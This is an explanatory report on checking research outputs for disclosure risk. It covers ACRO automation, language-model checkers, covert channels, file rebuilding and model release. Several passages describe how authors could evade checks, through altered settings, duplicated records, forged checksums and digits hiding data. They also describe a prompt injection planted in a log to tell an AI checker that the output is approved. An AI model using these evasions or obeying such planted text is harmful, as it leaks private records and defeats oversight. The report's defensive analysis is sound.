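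Ten minutes is probably too short for the outputs left after software has handled the easy ones, since the OpenSAFELY timings suggest that these take much longer. At thirty minutes each, the organisation needs 133 people instead of 44. It would need still more if nobody could concentrate on this work all day. Under the Dutch limit of two hours a day, even the most favourable case, with 333 hours of checking, would require about 167 checkers.

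In 2024, Green and colleagues expected software to replace one of the two checkers and make the other's job easier. The last row of the table is closest to that arrangement. If the remaining checker still spends ten minutes on each routine output, the organisation needs 244 staff. It can get down to 44 only by letting software release most outputs without anyone looking at them.

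## Automating the routine checks

At British research data centres, a person generally makes the final decision to release an output. Several centres have been testing a system in which a program checks each output first. The main program is ACRO, short for "automatic checking of research outputs", which began as a prototype for Eurostat. A team led from the University of the West of England rebuilt and extended it in 2023 under a project named SACRO (the added S stands for "semi").

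### How ACRO works

ACRO is a free package for the programming language Python. The researcher loads it inside the secure environment and opens a session, and ACRO reads the data holder's settings from a configuration file. Preen and colleagues list the default settings:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Fewest people or firms behind a table cell | 10 |
| Fewest residual degrees of freedom in a regression | 10 |
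| Share of a cell's total held by its two largest contributors | Under 90% |
| p ratio (the small contributions as a share of the largest) | At least 0.1 |
| Fewest people in a survival table or graph | 10 |
| Treat zeros as disclosive | Yes |
| Check for missing values | No |

The researcher works as usual until a result seems worth publishing, then repeats the command with a prefix. For a cross-tabulation in Python, `pandas.crosstab` becomes `acro.crosstab`, and the rest of the line stays the same. The R and Stata versions call the same Python code, so a table should get the same result in all three languages.

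ACRO runs the tests as it makes the table, while it still has the records behind each cell. It builds a second table that counts the contributors, and others for the dominance tests, then checks every cell against the settings. In an example from Preen and colleagues, a researcher asks for mean grant income by year and type of grant, which gives 24 cells. Six have too few contributors, and a seventh has enough but fails the p% test. ACRO prints the reason beside each failing cell and marks the whole table as a fail. If the researcher has weighted the data, the tests still use the unweighted records, which prevents one common mistake.

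ACRO may mark an output for review instead of passing or failing it, for instance when the output contains negative amounts, which make the dominance tests meaningless. The researcher can remove a failed output, rework it, or switch on automatic suppression, which blanks the failing cells and is off by default. The researcher can also attach an exception request, and ACRO will record any text because a person has to judge the argument later.

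At the end, the researcher runs the `finalise` command. If a failed output still has no exception request, ACRO prompts for one. It then writes the outputs to a folder, with a report of all the test results and a checksum for each file. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so it no longer matches if someone alters the file.

The checker opens this folder in a viewer that OpenSAFELY developed. The viewer shows failing cells in red, next to the researcher's comments and exception requests. The checker can also look at the code. Once the checker has approved or rejected each output, the viewer packages the approved ones for release.

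### What a pass leaves out

Preen and colleagues define a pass as meeting a minimum set of checks that staff would normally have done by hand. A pass does not certify that an output is safe, and they expect a person to examine the output further.

ACRO's largest omission is that it does not compare outputs with each other. When it suppresses cells, it can recalculate the totals without them, so nobody can recover a hidden figure from the same table. In the earlier table of former students, the college row would show 21 men, a blank for the 8 women and a total of 21. But if another table in the same paper gives 29 college students, a reader can subtract 21 from 29 to recover the 8. ACRO would pass the 29, since it tests each output alone. Preen and colleagues give two reasons for this gap. Data holders seldom have clear rules for such comparisons, and a program that checks each result as it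 is created does not have the other results available.

ACRO also handles few kinds of graph. It can test a histogram by the rules for frequency tables and protect a survival curve by rounding, but a person must check most other plots. The researcher can add any other file to the submission, such as a script or an unusual model, and ACRO marks it as unsupported so that the checker knows it is untested.

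For regressions, the test checks only the residual degrees of freedom, so it would pass the model that revealed a single judge's pay. Preen and colleagues plan to add a minimum group size for regressions, which would catch that case.

### The consensus statement and the pilots

SACRO's *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023) supports wider use of semi-automated checking, in which software grades outputs green, amber or red. At least one person should still check every output, including the green ones, but a centre may go from two checkers to one.

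The statement recommends that centres test any system thoroughly before adopting it, and monitor the error rates of both people and machines. Members of the public whom the project consulted worried that checkers might stop concentrating when they see a green report. A second checker who trusts the first poses a similar problem, but the software will be right about routine tables so often that relying on it will seem sensible.

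By the end of October 2023, organisations including ONS, OpenSAFELY, HDR UK and Public Health Scotland had adopted the statement, according to the project's final report, *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, by Smith, Albashir and colleagues.

The same report describes the most direct comparison with human checkers. Staff at the Grampian Data Safe Haven in Scotland ran ACRO on code and output files from past projects and concluded that it was as accurate as a human checker. They gave no figures. The result is hard to judge without knowing how many disclosive outputs the sample contained or how many the human checkers had missed, but it does suggest that ACRO could handle the ordinary outputs of a working centre.

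Smith and colleagues expected the software to be available in most British research data centres before the end of 2025. Progress appears to have been slower. ONS began testing it in a pilot in early 2025, but DARE UK's *SOAR* describes a service in which two people still check every output independently. During the pilot, DARE UK reported that the Python version worked inside the ONS system but the Stata and R versions had compatibility problems.

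Other trials had problems because researchers' software and code varied. Some users had old versions of their statistical software. Others used the Stata command `xi: regress`, which creates indicator variables and fits a regression in one step, and ACRO could not interpret it. According to DARE UK, the developers asked users to do the two steps separately. When a checking tool works by wrapping familiar commands, users will keep running commands that it does not yet cover.

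The health data environment for the East of England seems to have gone furthest. At a webinar in July 2026, its team reported using ACRO and the viewer in practice for routine descriptive statistics, with people still reviewing complex outputs (slides published by DARE UK, 2026). The team credited the software with better consistency and easier auditing. Health and university partners across the north of England tried the software for analyses that span several organisations, and found that the organisations first had to agree on shared terms and on who was responsible for what (University of Sheffield, *Pioneering PANORAMA project publishes key findings to transform health data research*). The UK Data Service, which has run a secure environment since 2011, is running another trial.

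These accounts mostly cover whether centres can install the software and whether people like using it. They do not give the numbers of disclosive outputs that ACRO caught and missed, which centres should monitor according to the consensus statement. DARE UK says centres need more funding and support to move the tools from testing into everyday use.

### Checking outside the author's reach

ACRO runs in the researcher's own session and tests only the commands that the researcher chooses to prefix. This design works well for honest researchers because they find out at once whether a table will pass, and the program can count the people behind each cell without anyone having to supply the counts. Preen and colleagues point out that testing a finished result is much harder because the researcher has to supply far more information.

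An author has several ways to get a disclosive table through the checks. For example, the command that opens a session accepts a different configuration file, so the author could supply one with a threshold of 1. The viewer can display the settings, so an attentive checker might notice the change.

Changing the records is harder to spot. Suppose a cell contains two people, who earn £30,000 and £50,000. Before asking for the mean, the author replaces each person's row with ten copies. ACRO now counts 20 contributors, the two largest account for only 12.5% of the total, and the cell passes every test. The mean is still £40,000, so either person can work out the other's pay.

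The author could also replace the tests, because Python allows a program to redefine existing commands while it is running. ACRO depends on this feature to add its checks to ordinary commands. The checksums don't prevent tampering either, because the author's session produces them. Someone who edits a table can calculate a new checksum and change the report to match. A checksum protects a file only once a copy of the checksum is stored where the author cannot change it.

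For untrusted code, the data holder would have to run the tests in a separate process that the code's author cannot alter, with its own copy of the settings, and recompute the result from the original records. The review procedure of the International COVID-19 Data Alliance, ICODA (2021), offers a precedent for repeating an analysis. In exceptional circumstances, reviewers can recreate the researcher's workspace, rerun the analysis and check that the results match. This step was meant to confirm that the results were sound, but it would also expose a table that someone had edited by hand.

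Rerunning the script would not expose the copied rows, because the script would copy them again and produce the same mean. To catch the copying, the data holder's own code has to trace each cell back to the original records and count the different people in it. This is simple for a table of pay by region. It is much harder when the script's author has spent months cleaning and combining variables, because the data holder's code must either rebuild those variables or use them unchecked. For complicated work, somebody may still have to read the script.

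A data holder can avoid some of the work of checking outputs by restricting the form they take. *ReLEAF* (2026) discusses MORF, a platform for education research that runs code from outside researchers but returns only common measures of a model's predictions, such as accuracy. Its operators do not need to foresee every table a researcher might produce, but researchers who need a table have to use another platform.

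### Language models as checkers

ACRO checks only numbers, so people have to review the text. Log files, code comments and the prose around a table could all identify a patient or a firm, and a language model can read them quickly.

Companies have a similar problem when staff paste documents into chatbots. In *Your Sensitive Data Has Left the Chat*, a study from the cybersecurity college SANS Technology Institute, Davis (2026) set out to evaluate how well large and small language models classify sensitive data. Davis argues that most commercial data-loss prevention products look for keywords or fixed patterns, whereas sensitivity depends on context. A nine-digit number may be a social security number or a part number, and a sentence can reveal someone's illness without containing any recognisable code.

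*REDACT* (2026), a test of personal-information detectors in 25 languages, supports the argument about context. It compared five detectors on 1,000 records. In the table below, the overall score gives credit when a detector marks part of the right passage, and recall is the share of the most sensitive items the detector found.

| Detector | Overall score | Recall on the most sensitive items |
|---|---|---|
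| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.74 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.57 |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.42 |
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.07 |

Presidio, an open-source tool that relies heavily on pattern matching, missed nearly all of the most sensitive items. The two general language models did far better but still missed about a quarter of them. Newer models would probably miss fewer.

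Pattern matching works well when the information has a fixed format. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a large collection of scanned documents, tested four detectors on 1,773 hand-annotated documents. Presidio found 97% of the documents with a social security number, and Microsoft's commercial service found 70%. The audit also cites a study in which language models were worse than a pattern-based method at finding these numbers. But none of the four detectors could detect seven of the eleven types of sensitive information that the auditors recorded, and the auditors went back to annotating by hand. A data holder would do best to use patterns for identity numbers and a language model for the rest.

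Reported detection rates are higher for systems built for one kind of document. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) collects results, many of them from medical records, in which systems based on large language models find about 95 to 98% of personal details. It also cites an evaluation in which 95% counted as acceptable for highly sensitive health information. That standard seems low for a file intended for publication. If a log file contains 20 names and the detector has a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, it has only a 36% chance of finding them all.

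A detector that scores well on one dataset may also do poorly on another. In *Detection of Personal Data in Structured Datasets Using a Large Language Model* (2025), the specialised detector CASSED was nearly perfect on an artificial dataset but often missed personal data in real ones. GPT-4o did worse than CASSED on the artificial data but missed less on the real data. A centre should therefore test a detector on the centre's own past outputs before using it.

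All these studies measure how well software finds personal details, which is only a small part of output checking. The table with two diabetic men in one cell contains no personal names, dates or numbers. To detect the problem, a model would have to recognise that the count is small, work out what a reader might already know, and perhaps take account of last year's paper. High recall on names is not evidence that it can do this. For now, a language model looks more useful as an extra check on text than as a replacement for ACRO's arithmetic.

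An output can contain text written to mislead the model that checks it. For example, the author of a log file could include a line telling any AI reader that staff have already approved the contents. Filters for such instructions make many mistakes. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined one that caught about 86% of hostile texts and wrongly flagged about 21% of harmless ones. The data holder can limit the damage by letting the model flag outputs but never clear them. An author who fools the model then only avoids a flag, and the output still has to pass every other check.

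### False alarms

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when bad outputs are rare. Suppose that one output in 10,000 is bad, and that a detector catches 90% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. Among a million outputs, 100 are bad, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 good ones, which is 9,999. Only about one in 110 of its 10,089 flags is therefore correct.

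For the organisation with 10,000 outputs a day, this means about 101 flags a day. If two people spend half an hour each on every flag, the work takes 101 hours a day and needs 13 or 14 full-time staff, who will find a bad output on most days. The detector will miss another bad output about every ten days. The greater danger may be that a checker who has dismissed a hundred false alarms in a row will also dismiss the real one.

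These rates are not unusually poor. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial filter for harmful messages, such as scams and grooming, and measured 88.6% detection and 1.3% false alarms in English. At those rates, if one message in 10,000 were harmful, about one in 148 flagged messages would be harmful.

The table shows how the result changes with each assumption, again for 10,000 outputs a day:

| Bad outputs | Detection | False alarms | Flags a day | Share of flags that are real |
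|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 1% | 101 | 1 in 112 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 1% | 101 | 1 in 101 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 11 | 1 in 12 |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 1% | 189 | About 1 in 2 |
| 1 in 20 | 90% | 1% | 545 | About 5 in 6 |

Catching every bad output hardly raises the share of flags that are correct, while cutting false alarms tenfold raises it almost tenfold. But the frequency of bad outputs matters most. Honest mistakes are common, and if one output in 20 is faulty, roughly the refusal rate at the Virtual Microdata Laboratory, most flags are worth a checker's time. Deliberate theft is presumably far rarer, though nobody knows how rare, so most of the same detector's flags for theft would be false alarms. A detector's record on mistakes is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness against theft.

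The false-alarm rate also depends on which harmless outputs the detector checks. The filter in *SITO* flagged none of the 99 harmless messages on unrelated subjects, but it flagged 5.8% of the harmless messages that differed from a harmful one by only a few words. A centre whose researchers often publish tables close to the threshold should expect a higher false-alarm rate than it would measure on random files.

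Requiring two detectors to agree would help if their mistakes were independent. With the original rates, the pair would catch 81% of bad outputs and wrongly flag only one good output in 10,000, so nearly half of the flags would be real. But two language models trained on similar text will probably make many of the same mistakes. For a suspected small cell, a recount from the original records is a better second test, because it establishes how many people are in the cell without needing a human reviewer. A recount can't determine whether a column of ordinary-looking numbers encodes other information.

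## Searching for hidden content

Suppose a researcher asks to release the average hourly wage in each of 100 occupations. Every average covers hundreds of people, no one person dominates any of them, and recalculating them from the original records confirms the numbers. The table passes every disclosure test. But its first entry is £14.3072918846, and readers need only the pounds and pence. The other eight digits may be what the calculation produced, or the researcher may have replaced them with part of somebody's tax record.

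Disclosure tests can't distinguish a genuine figure from one that hides a message, because they measure how many people lie behind a figure and how much each one contributes. Inspecting the digits doesn't help either, since the last digits of a genuine average look random, and so does an encrypted message. A data holder worried about hidden content therefore does better to remove the places where it could be than to search for it.

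### The confinement problem

Computer scientists have worked on a version of this problem for half a century. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives confidential data to a program that someone else owns. The confinement problem is how to run such a program so that it cannot pass the data to its owner. Lampson pointed out that a customer can use wrong answers as evidence for a complaint but will usually see no sign of a leak.

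The program could save the data in a file that its owner can open, or send the owner a message. These routes are fairly easy to block once someone has found them all. A subtler program could vary how heavily it uses the machine, while another program measures the resulting changes in speed. Lampson called this a covert channel, a route not intended to carry information.

Lampson classed the bill for the program's services as a legitimate channel, because the owner is supposed to receive it, but the program could still hide data in it. He thought that restricting the bill's form would still leave room for a few bits or tens of bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). To prevent even that leakage, he proposed that the customer determine the bill, normally by calculating it from the owner's published terms. For covert channels, he accepted that a customer might prefer to limit their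 capacity and tolerate some leakage, because closing them completely could be expensive.

In a research data centre, the data holder corresponds to Lampson's customer and the code's author to his owner. The wage table is a legitimate channel under Lampson's categories, since the code's author is supposed to receive it. The spare digits in the table are still a covert channel in the ordinary sense, because nobody meant them to carry information.

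According to lecture notes from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that a system can close its legitimate channels with little loss of speed, but that closing the covert ones would slow it unreasonably. His claim about legitimate channels is plausible for a bill, which the customer can calculate, but much less so for a research table, since the data holder usually doesn't know what it should contain.

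### How much room a table has

A decimal digit has ten possible values, so it can hold log₂ 10 bits, or about 3.32. If a table has n numbers with d unneeded digits each, the spare digits have room for at most

n × d × log₂ 10 bits.

For the wage table, that is 100 × 8 × 3.32, or about 2,660 bits (some 330 bytes). An author could use these bits to record one yes-or-no fact about each of 2,660 people, or the dates of birth of about 175 people at 15 bits each.

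Rounding works very well. Each digit that the data holder removes from all 100 numbers takes away 332 bits of room for hidden data, and rounding the wages to the penny removes the spare digits. Most papers lose nothing by this, though it can make further calculations less accurate. The data holder has to round the figures after the author's code has finished, because an author who does the rounding can still hide information by choosing whether each figure goes up or down. A trained model is much harder to deal with, since it may contain millions of numbers.

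Rounding seldom removes all the room for hidden content, because the author's other choices could also carry information. The table below lists some of these choices for a wage table with a page of commentary.

| What the author can vary | Example | Most it can hold | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare digits | Eight in each of 100 averages | 2,660 bits | The data holder rounds the figures |
| Order of the rows | 100 occupations in any order | 525 bits | A fixed order, such as alphabetical |
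| The last published digit | Each average either correct or a penny too high | 100 bits | The data holder recomputes the figures |
| Wording | Two equally good phrases in 50 places | 50 bits | No free text |
| The analysis itself | One of 1,000 defensible models | 10 bits | The author commits to a model before seeing the records |

Together these come to about 3,350 bits. Rounding and a fixed order cut the total to 160 bits, and recomputing the averages cuts it to 60. The last two remedies are the hardest to accept, because a paper needs words and statisticians normally choose a model by trying several.

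Whether 60 bits matter depends on what the code's author wants to learn. Stealing one yes-or-no fact about each of UK Biobank's 500,000 participants would take about 190 wage tables with all their spare digits, but more than 8,000 tables with 60 bits each. Limiting how much each table can hide is therefore a good defence against bulk theft by a researcher who releases a few tables a year. It is weaker for an organisation that releases 10,000 outputs a day, because one author's code might produce enough tables within a day. It gives almost no protection to a person the author has singled out, since one bit is enough to reveal whether a certain politician has a certain illness.

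### File types, sizes and logs

A file can also hold content outside the numbers it reports. A spreadsheet can contain hidden rows, extra sheets and pivot tables, which are interactive summaries that may keep a copy of the records behind them. OpenSAFELY avoids most of this by accepting only a few simple file types. Tables must be CSV files, which are plain text with commas between the values. Figures may be JPEG, PNG or SVG images, and anything else must be plain text or JSON, a text format for structured data. A researcher who wants to use another type must write in to explain why it matters.

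Checkers can easily miss data in a complicated file format, even when nobody has tried to hide it. In August 2023, the Police Service of Northern Ireland answered a freedom of information request with a spreadsheet that still contained a second sheet. That sheet listed the surname, rank, department and location of about 10,000 officers and staff, and nobody noticed it during the checks. The Cabinet Office's *Information Security Review 2023 Final Report* (2025) found that hidden data was a common theme in such incidents.

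One item on the Cabinet Office's checklist for senior officials is whether their departments routinely convert statistical releases to CSV, because a CSV file has no hidden features and the reviewer sees exactly what readers will get. This is sound advice, but somebody still has to read the file. The review containing the checklist also describes a CSV file that the Cabinet Office itself published in 2019, which contained the names of more than 1,000 people on the New Year Honours list, along with some of their home addresses, and stayed online for over two hours.

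A file's name may not match its type. In its guidelines for gateways between networks, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, recommends examining the file's header and checking that the whole file conforms to its format. It also recommends unpacking archives, decrypting encrypted files, and blocking anything the gateway's filter cannot inspect.

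A short list of permitted file types is inconvenient for researchers, and Green and colleagues recommend a fairly long one that covers most research but is still easy to check. Their advice assumes good faith, though they note that some data services worry about hidden information. For untrusted code, a list even shorter than OpenSAFELY's seems sensible. An SVG file, for example, describes a picture in text and can include scripts and the near-exact position of every point. A PNG image of the same graph contains neither, but it can still carry notes in its metadata and colour variations too small to see. It is safest for the data holder to draw the graph from a checked table. OpenSAFELY already recommends releasing the table and drawing the graph outside, for convenience.

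OpenSAFELY also limits tables to 5,000 rows and files to 16 megabytes. These limits stop someone from taking the whole dataset and barely inconvenience honest researchers, since a table that long is hardly ever fit for a paper. They do much less to prevent hidden content, so the figures also need to be rounded. A table with 5,000 rows and ten columns of numbers has 500 times as many figures as the wage table, and eight spare digits in each could hold about 166,000 bytes.

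Log files, which record what happened as a program ran, are harder to control because they mix results with warnings and messages in no fixed form. OpenSAFELY used to release them, but checkers found it difficult to separate the results from everything else, according to its *Updated disclosure control guidance*. Researchers must now put results in separate files and read their logs inside the secure environment. They can request the release of a log only in exceptional circumstances, for instance to discuss an error with a programmer who has no access, and must first delete all unnecessary data from a copy. These rules make finding faults slower, especially when only some members of a team can log in.

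HTML, the format of web pages, causes similar trouble. An HTML report can combine text, tables and graphs, but it can also contain code and JavaScript that are difficult to check. OpenSAFELY noticed that many researchers were submitting HTML files that held a single table and no text. It does not normally accept HTML, and its guidance reserves the format for reports that need both text and tables. Researchers are asked to remove scripts and styling from these reports, and to also supply each result separately. OpenSAFELY introduced these rules to save time, but they also remove a lot of material that nobody could have searched properly.

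### Rebuilding the file

Building a new file is safer than stripping the submitted one, because stripping removes only what the data holder thought to remove. The data holder's own program reads the values from the submitted table, checks each one, and writes them into a new file with its own layout. Anything the program does not copy is left out, including content nobody knew was there.

GCSB's *Content Filtering* (2025), a chapter of the security manual from New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, supports this preference. GCSB considers removing unwanted parts ("sanitisation") less secure than converting to another format, which separates the data from their presentation. Examples include turning a spreadsheet into CSV and a PDF into plain text. GCSB also recommends checking that numeric fields contain only numbers, that other fields use only permitted characters, and that everything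 falls within a set length. The filter then blocks whatever the rules do not expressly allow.

For the wage table, the rules could be very strict:

- The first column must contain an occupation from the official list, in alphabetical order.
- The second must contain a number between 0 and 500, which the program rounds to two decimal places.
- There are no other columns, notes or comments.

The new file has no metadata or spare digits, and the author can't choose the order of its contents. It may still contain false figures, because a wage of £14.31 is a valid entry whether or not it is true. The author also loses control over the layout, and someone has to write rules for each kind of table. This is reasonable for an organisation that releases thousands of similar outputs, but a nuisance for a centre where every project is different. All the process can do with prose is convert it to plain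 text.

A malformed file can exploit a bug in the program that reads it and take control of that program, which would be worse than a leak of 330 bytes. In *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake*, guidance from the American defence research agency DARPA, Bratus advises generating the checking code automatically from a formal description of the format, so that it provably makes every check. Few research data centres would go that far, but they can get much of the benefit by accepting only formats as simple as CSV and running the reading program where it has no access to the confidential records.

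Checkers should review the rebuilt file and not the original, since the rebuilt one is what leaves.

### Re-running, recomputing and reading the code

None of these measures shows where the figures came from. ICODA's reviewers can re-run the author's script in a clean copy of the environment, which would expose a figure altered by hand or text pasted in. Green and colleagues describe a data service that applies a related rule to notebooks, which mix code with its results. The service treats a notebook as a script that must run and produce the requested outputs. OpenSAFELY's design gives much the same assurance, because the results come from logged jobs.

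Rerunning the analysis mostly takes computing time, plus some care with software versions and random numbers. If a method uses random numbers without a fixed seed, even a result with no hidden content will differ on the second run.

Re-running a script does not expose content that the script itself hides, just as it does not expose the copied rows that would get past ACRO. A script that writes parts of a record into the spare digits will do so again, and the new file will match the submitted one. Running the script on artificial records is not much better, since the script can behave differently when it detects them.

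Independent recomputation deals with dishonest code. The author describes the table in words, for example "mean hourly wage by occupation, employees aged 16 and over". The data holder calculates it with its own program and releases that version instead of the author's. This is close to Lampson's remedy for the bill, in which the customer does the calculation. The author controls only what to ask for. The two versions may differ in the tenth decimal place even without dishonesty, because programs round intermediate results differently, so the comparison should cover only the digits that readers will see.

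Recomputing everything means doing the work twice, and complicated data preparation can make this impractical, just as it can make recounting contributors impractical. Spot checks take less work. If an author has altered 20 of 100 published averages and the data holder recomputes ten at random, the chance that at least one of the ten is wrong is 90%. If the author has altered only one, the chance is 10%. Spot checks therefore discourage anyone who wants to hide a lot, and limits on capacity also work best against such people.

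When recomputation is too difficult, a reviewer can read the code and check what each line contributes to the result. A script for average wages has to select people, group them and calculate means. It has no obvious need to look up one person's record or to convert text into numbers just before saving the table. A reviewer who finds such a line can ask about it without proving what it does.

Reading the code takes an expert's time and becomes unreliable as scripts get longer. A few thousand lines of legitimate data-cleaning code contain many odd-looking steps, and a dishonest author can make a harmful step look like one of them. The data holder can make reading easier by limiting script length, allowing only well-known packages, and refusing code that people can't read.

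Checkers should also treat the script itself as an output, because researchers often publish their code. OpenSAFELY's researchers write their scripts outside the secure environment using dummy records, so a script cannot contain real records that its author has never seen. In an interactive centre, the author can see the records while writing the script and could copy them into it. A checker there should query any long list of numbers or block of unreadable text, and ask the author to move it to a separate file or do without it.

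### Content aimed at the recipient

Some hidden payloads are meant to affect the person or machine that opens the file, and reveal nothing about anyone in the data.

Converting a spreadsheet to CSV removes its macros (small programs stored inside the file), but many spreadsheet programs still treat a cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula and may calculate it when the file opens. Depending on the program and its settings, a formula can contact an outside address or pass on the contents of other cells. GCSB's check on numeric fields would stop a formula in a column of wages. In a column of labels, the data holder can accept only labels from a fixed list, or at least refuse those that begin like a formula.

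Web pages and PDF files can also contain scripts. GCSB recommends blocking all active content at the boundary, and the Australian Signals Directorate gives removing JavaScript from PDFs as an example of sanitisation. Conversion is again the stronger measure, though GCSB's *Data Import and Export* says only that it can destroy most malicious active content. A released analysis script can't be treated this way, because it is supposed to run. Recipients should first run it on an isolated computer with nothing valuable on it, as the Australian Signals Directorate recommends for any executable file that an organisation imports.

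Instructions aimed at an AI assistant can be ordinary text rather than code. If someone asks an assistant to summarise a report, a footnote or a script's comments could contain instructions for the assistant to do something else, such as search the recipient's email. A human checker may miss these instructions if they are in white text on a white page. Converting the file to plain text makes them visible, and allowing only fixed labels in a table leaves nowhere to put them, but ordinary prose cannot be restricted in the same way. The Australian list of filtering techniques includes virus scans, format checks and keyword searches, but nothing designed for such instructions. A keyword search might catch a crude instruction, but its author can always choose other words. The recipient can do more than the checker to limit the risk, because an assistant that can only read the file and write a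 summary can do little harm, whatever the file contains.

Official guidance puts much of the responsibility on the recipient. In *Data transfers* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate asks organisations to scan whatever they import for malicious and active content, and to quarantine anything that fails until someone has reviewed it. GCSB adds that the reviewer must be a trusted person other than the one who supplied the data. Recipients should follow this advice even for files from a respected research data centre, since the centre may have checked them only for disclosure.

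Both agencies also want a digital signature on sensitive exports. For secret systems, the Australian Signals Directorate has a trusted person review the data and then sign them. The signature comes from the reviewer after the check, unlike a checksum made in the author's own session, so a recipient who verifies the signature knows that nobody has changed the file since the review.

These rules come from defence and intelligence, where organisations expect capable enemies. In May 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Cross domain approach and architecture*, guidance for any organisation that expects targeted attacks and would suffer badly from one. NCSC expects attackers who can exploit flaws that no one has yet fixed, and it warns against relying on a single appliance between two networks. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* describes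 the approach as a pipeline whose steps build up confidence in the data. A data holder could arrange its own checks this way, starting with the file type and going on to rebuilding, disclosure tests and a signature. Most research data centres do not face such attackers, so the whole pipeline would be excessive for them. The pipeline makes more sense where AI agents write the code and software makes most of the decisions.

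### Ryoan

The measures so far apply to the file. In *Ryoan*, Hunt, Zhu and colleagues (2016) tried to control everything else an untrusted program does. Their system is for people who want an outside company to process private data, for example to analyse genetic records or filter email. These users trust neither the company's software nor the computer it runs on.

Ryoan runs the software inside an enclave, a region of memory that the processor encrypts so that even the computer's operator cannot read it. The software may load whatever it needs at first. Then, for each piece of work:

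1. Ryoan reads the user's whole input and passes it to the software, which from that point has no access to the network or the disk.
2. The software does its work, using only temporary files in memory.
3. Ryoan pads or cuts the output to a length fixed in advance by a formula that depends only on the size of the input.
4. Ryoan returns the result and resets the software's memory.

For a spam filter, the fixed output length might be the length of the email plus a few characters for the score. An observer of the encrypted traffic then learns nothing from its size. Resetting the software between jobs prevents it from collecting one user's data and releasing it with the next job.

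Running time is harder to control. A program could signal an answer to the computer's operator by finishing early or late. Hunt and colleagues explain that making every job last equally long would close this channel, but they left that for future work. They do limit how often a program can use the channel by letting it process each input only once. If a job can end at one of eight set times, the program can reveal at most three bits (log₂ 8). This limit no longer holds if the program keeps its memory between jobs. Hunt and colleagues give the example of an email filter that leaks a password a little at a time while it processes later messages.

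This protection made the four test applications between 27% and 419% slower. Image recognition slowed least because each image already took about two seconds, while the health analysis slowed most because each record took about a millisecond and resetting the memory took up much of the time. The figures are partly estimates because the team had to simulate processor features that Ryoan needs but that were not yet available. Ryoan also does not defend against several known ways of spying on an enclave, such as watching which memory pages it uses.

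Ryoan returns its output to the owner of the data, so nobody has to check what the output contains. A research data centre gives the output to the author of the code, the person Ryoan is meant to keep it from. Padding a table to a standard length would hide its size but leave the spare digits unchanged. The rule that a program processes each input only once is also hard to adopt, because researchers run new code on the same records for months.

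A data holder can still use some of the design. It can wipe the working memory between jobs from different projects, cut off the network before the code sees any records, and release approved files at a fixed hour so that their timing carries no information. These steps are a small burden for a centre whose researchers already wait days for a decision, but would be a larger one for a service such as LISSY, which returns results within minutes.

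## Checking trained models and datasets

Some researchers want to take a trained model out of the data centre instead of a table. For example, a hospital might use a model trained on past patients' records to estimate a new patient's chance of survival. The model is mostly a file of numbers, called parameters, which a training program adjusts until the predictions match the records. The spare digits in a table of 100 average wages had room for about 2,660 bits of hidden content. A simple model that sorts text by subject can have 2.6 million parameters, each with spare digits that could also hide content.

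### Why inspection by eye fails

A checker can test a table by comparing the number of people in each cell with the threshold. Most parameters of a neural network depend on everyone in the training data, so there is no such group to count. A decision tree, which makes a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, is easier to check. Given enough time, a checker can confirm that no branch ends with a single person. But many models combine hundreds of trees, and someone who shares a branch with other people in every tree may still be the only one with that combination of branches.

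GRAIMATTER, a British project on releasing models from research data centres, produced DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022). The project's researchers concluded that nobody can tell whether a model is disclosive just by looking at it.

Some trained models contain records from their training data. The k-nearest neighbours method predicts a patient's outcome by finding the most similar past patients, so the model file has to include past patients' records. A support vector machine keeps the subset of records it needs to separate one category from another. Even an ordinary regression file can contain training records, because R's `glm` function saves the training data with the result by default. A checker who read only the coefficients, which are a safe statistic, might release a file that also contains every patient's row.

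Other models contain no records but still reveal something about them. The usual cause is overfitting, where a model fits the quirks of its training data as well as the general pattern. Careful training reduces this risk but does not remove it. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) warns that neural networks can unintentionally memorise details even without overtraining.

*Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)* (Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues, 2021) reports on interviews with 14 British research data centres and 6 elsewhere. None had a mature process for checking models, and they relied partly on manual checks that were probably inadequate.

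### Testing a model against chance

A checker who can't read a model can test it with an attack such as membership inference, which tries to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data. This matters most when everyone in the data has something sensitive in common. If a model predicts how well cancer treatment will work, everyone in its training data has had cancer. Learning that someone took part in a survey about schools would usually reveal much less.

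The attack works because many models are more confident about records from their training data than about new ones. To measure this, the data holder needs a second group of people whose records the researcher never received. In this invented example, a program looks at the model's confidence for each of 2,000 people and guesses which group they belong to:

| Group | Guessed "in the training data" | Guessed "not in it" |
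|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people in the training data | 600 | 400 |
| 1,000 people held back | 400 | 600 |

The program is right 1,200 times out of 2,000, or 60%. Tossing a coin would give about 50%, and with this many guesses luck would rarely shift the result by more than two percentage points. The model therefore treats the two groups differently. The same 60% from only 20 people would be much less convincing, because coin tosses would get at least 12 right about a quarter of the time.

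A 60% success rate may still mean little in practice, because the test used equal groups. If the 1,000 people in the training data came from a district of 100,000, a given resident would have a 1% chance of being among them. A positive guess from the same program would raise that to only about 1.5%.

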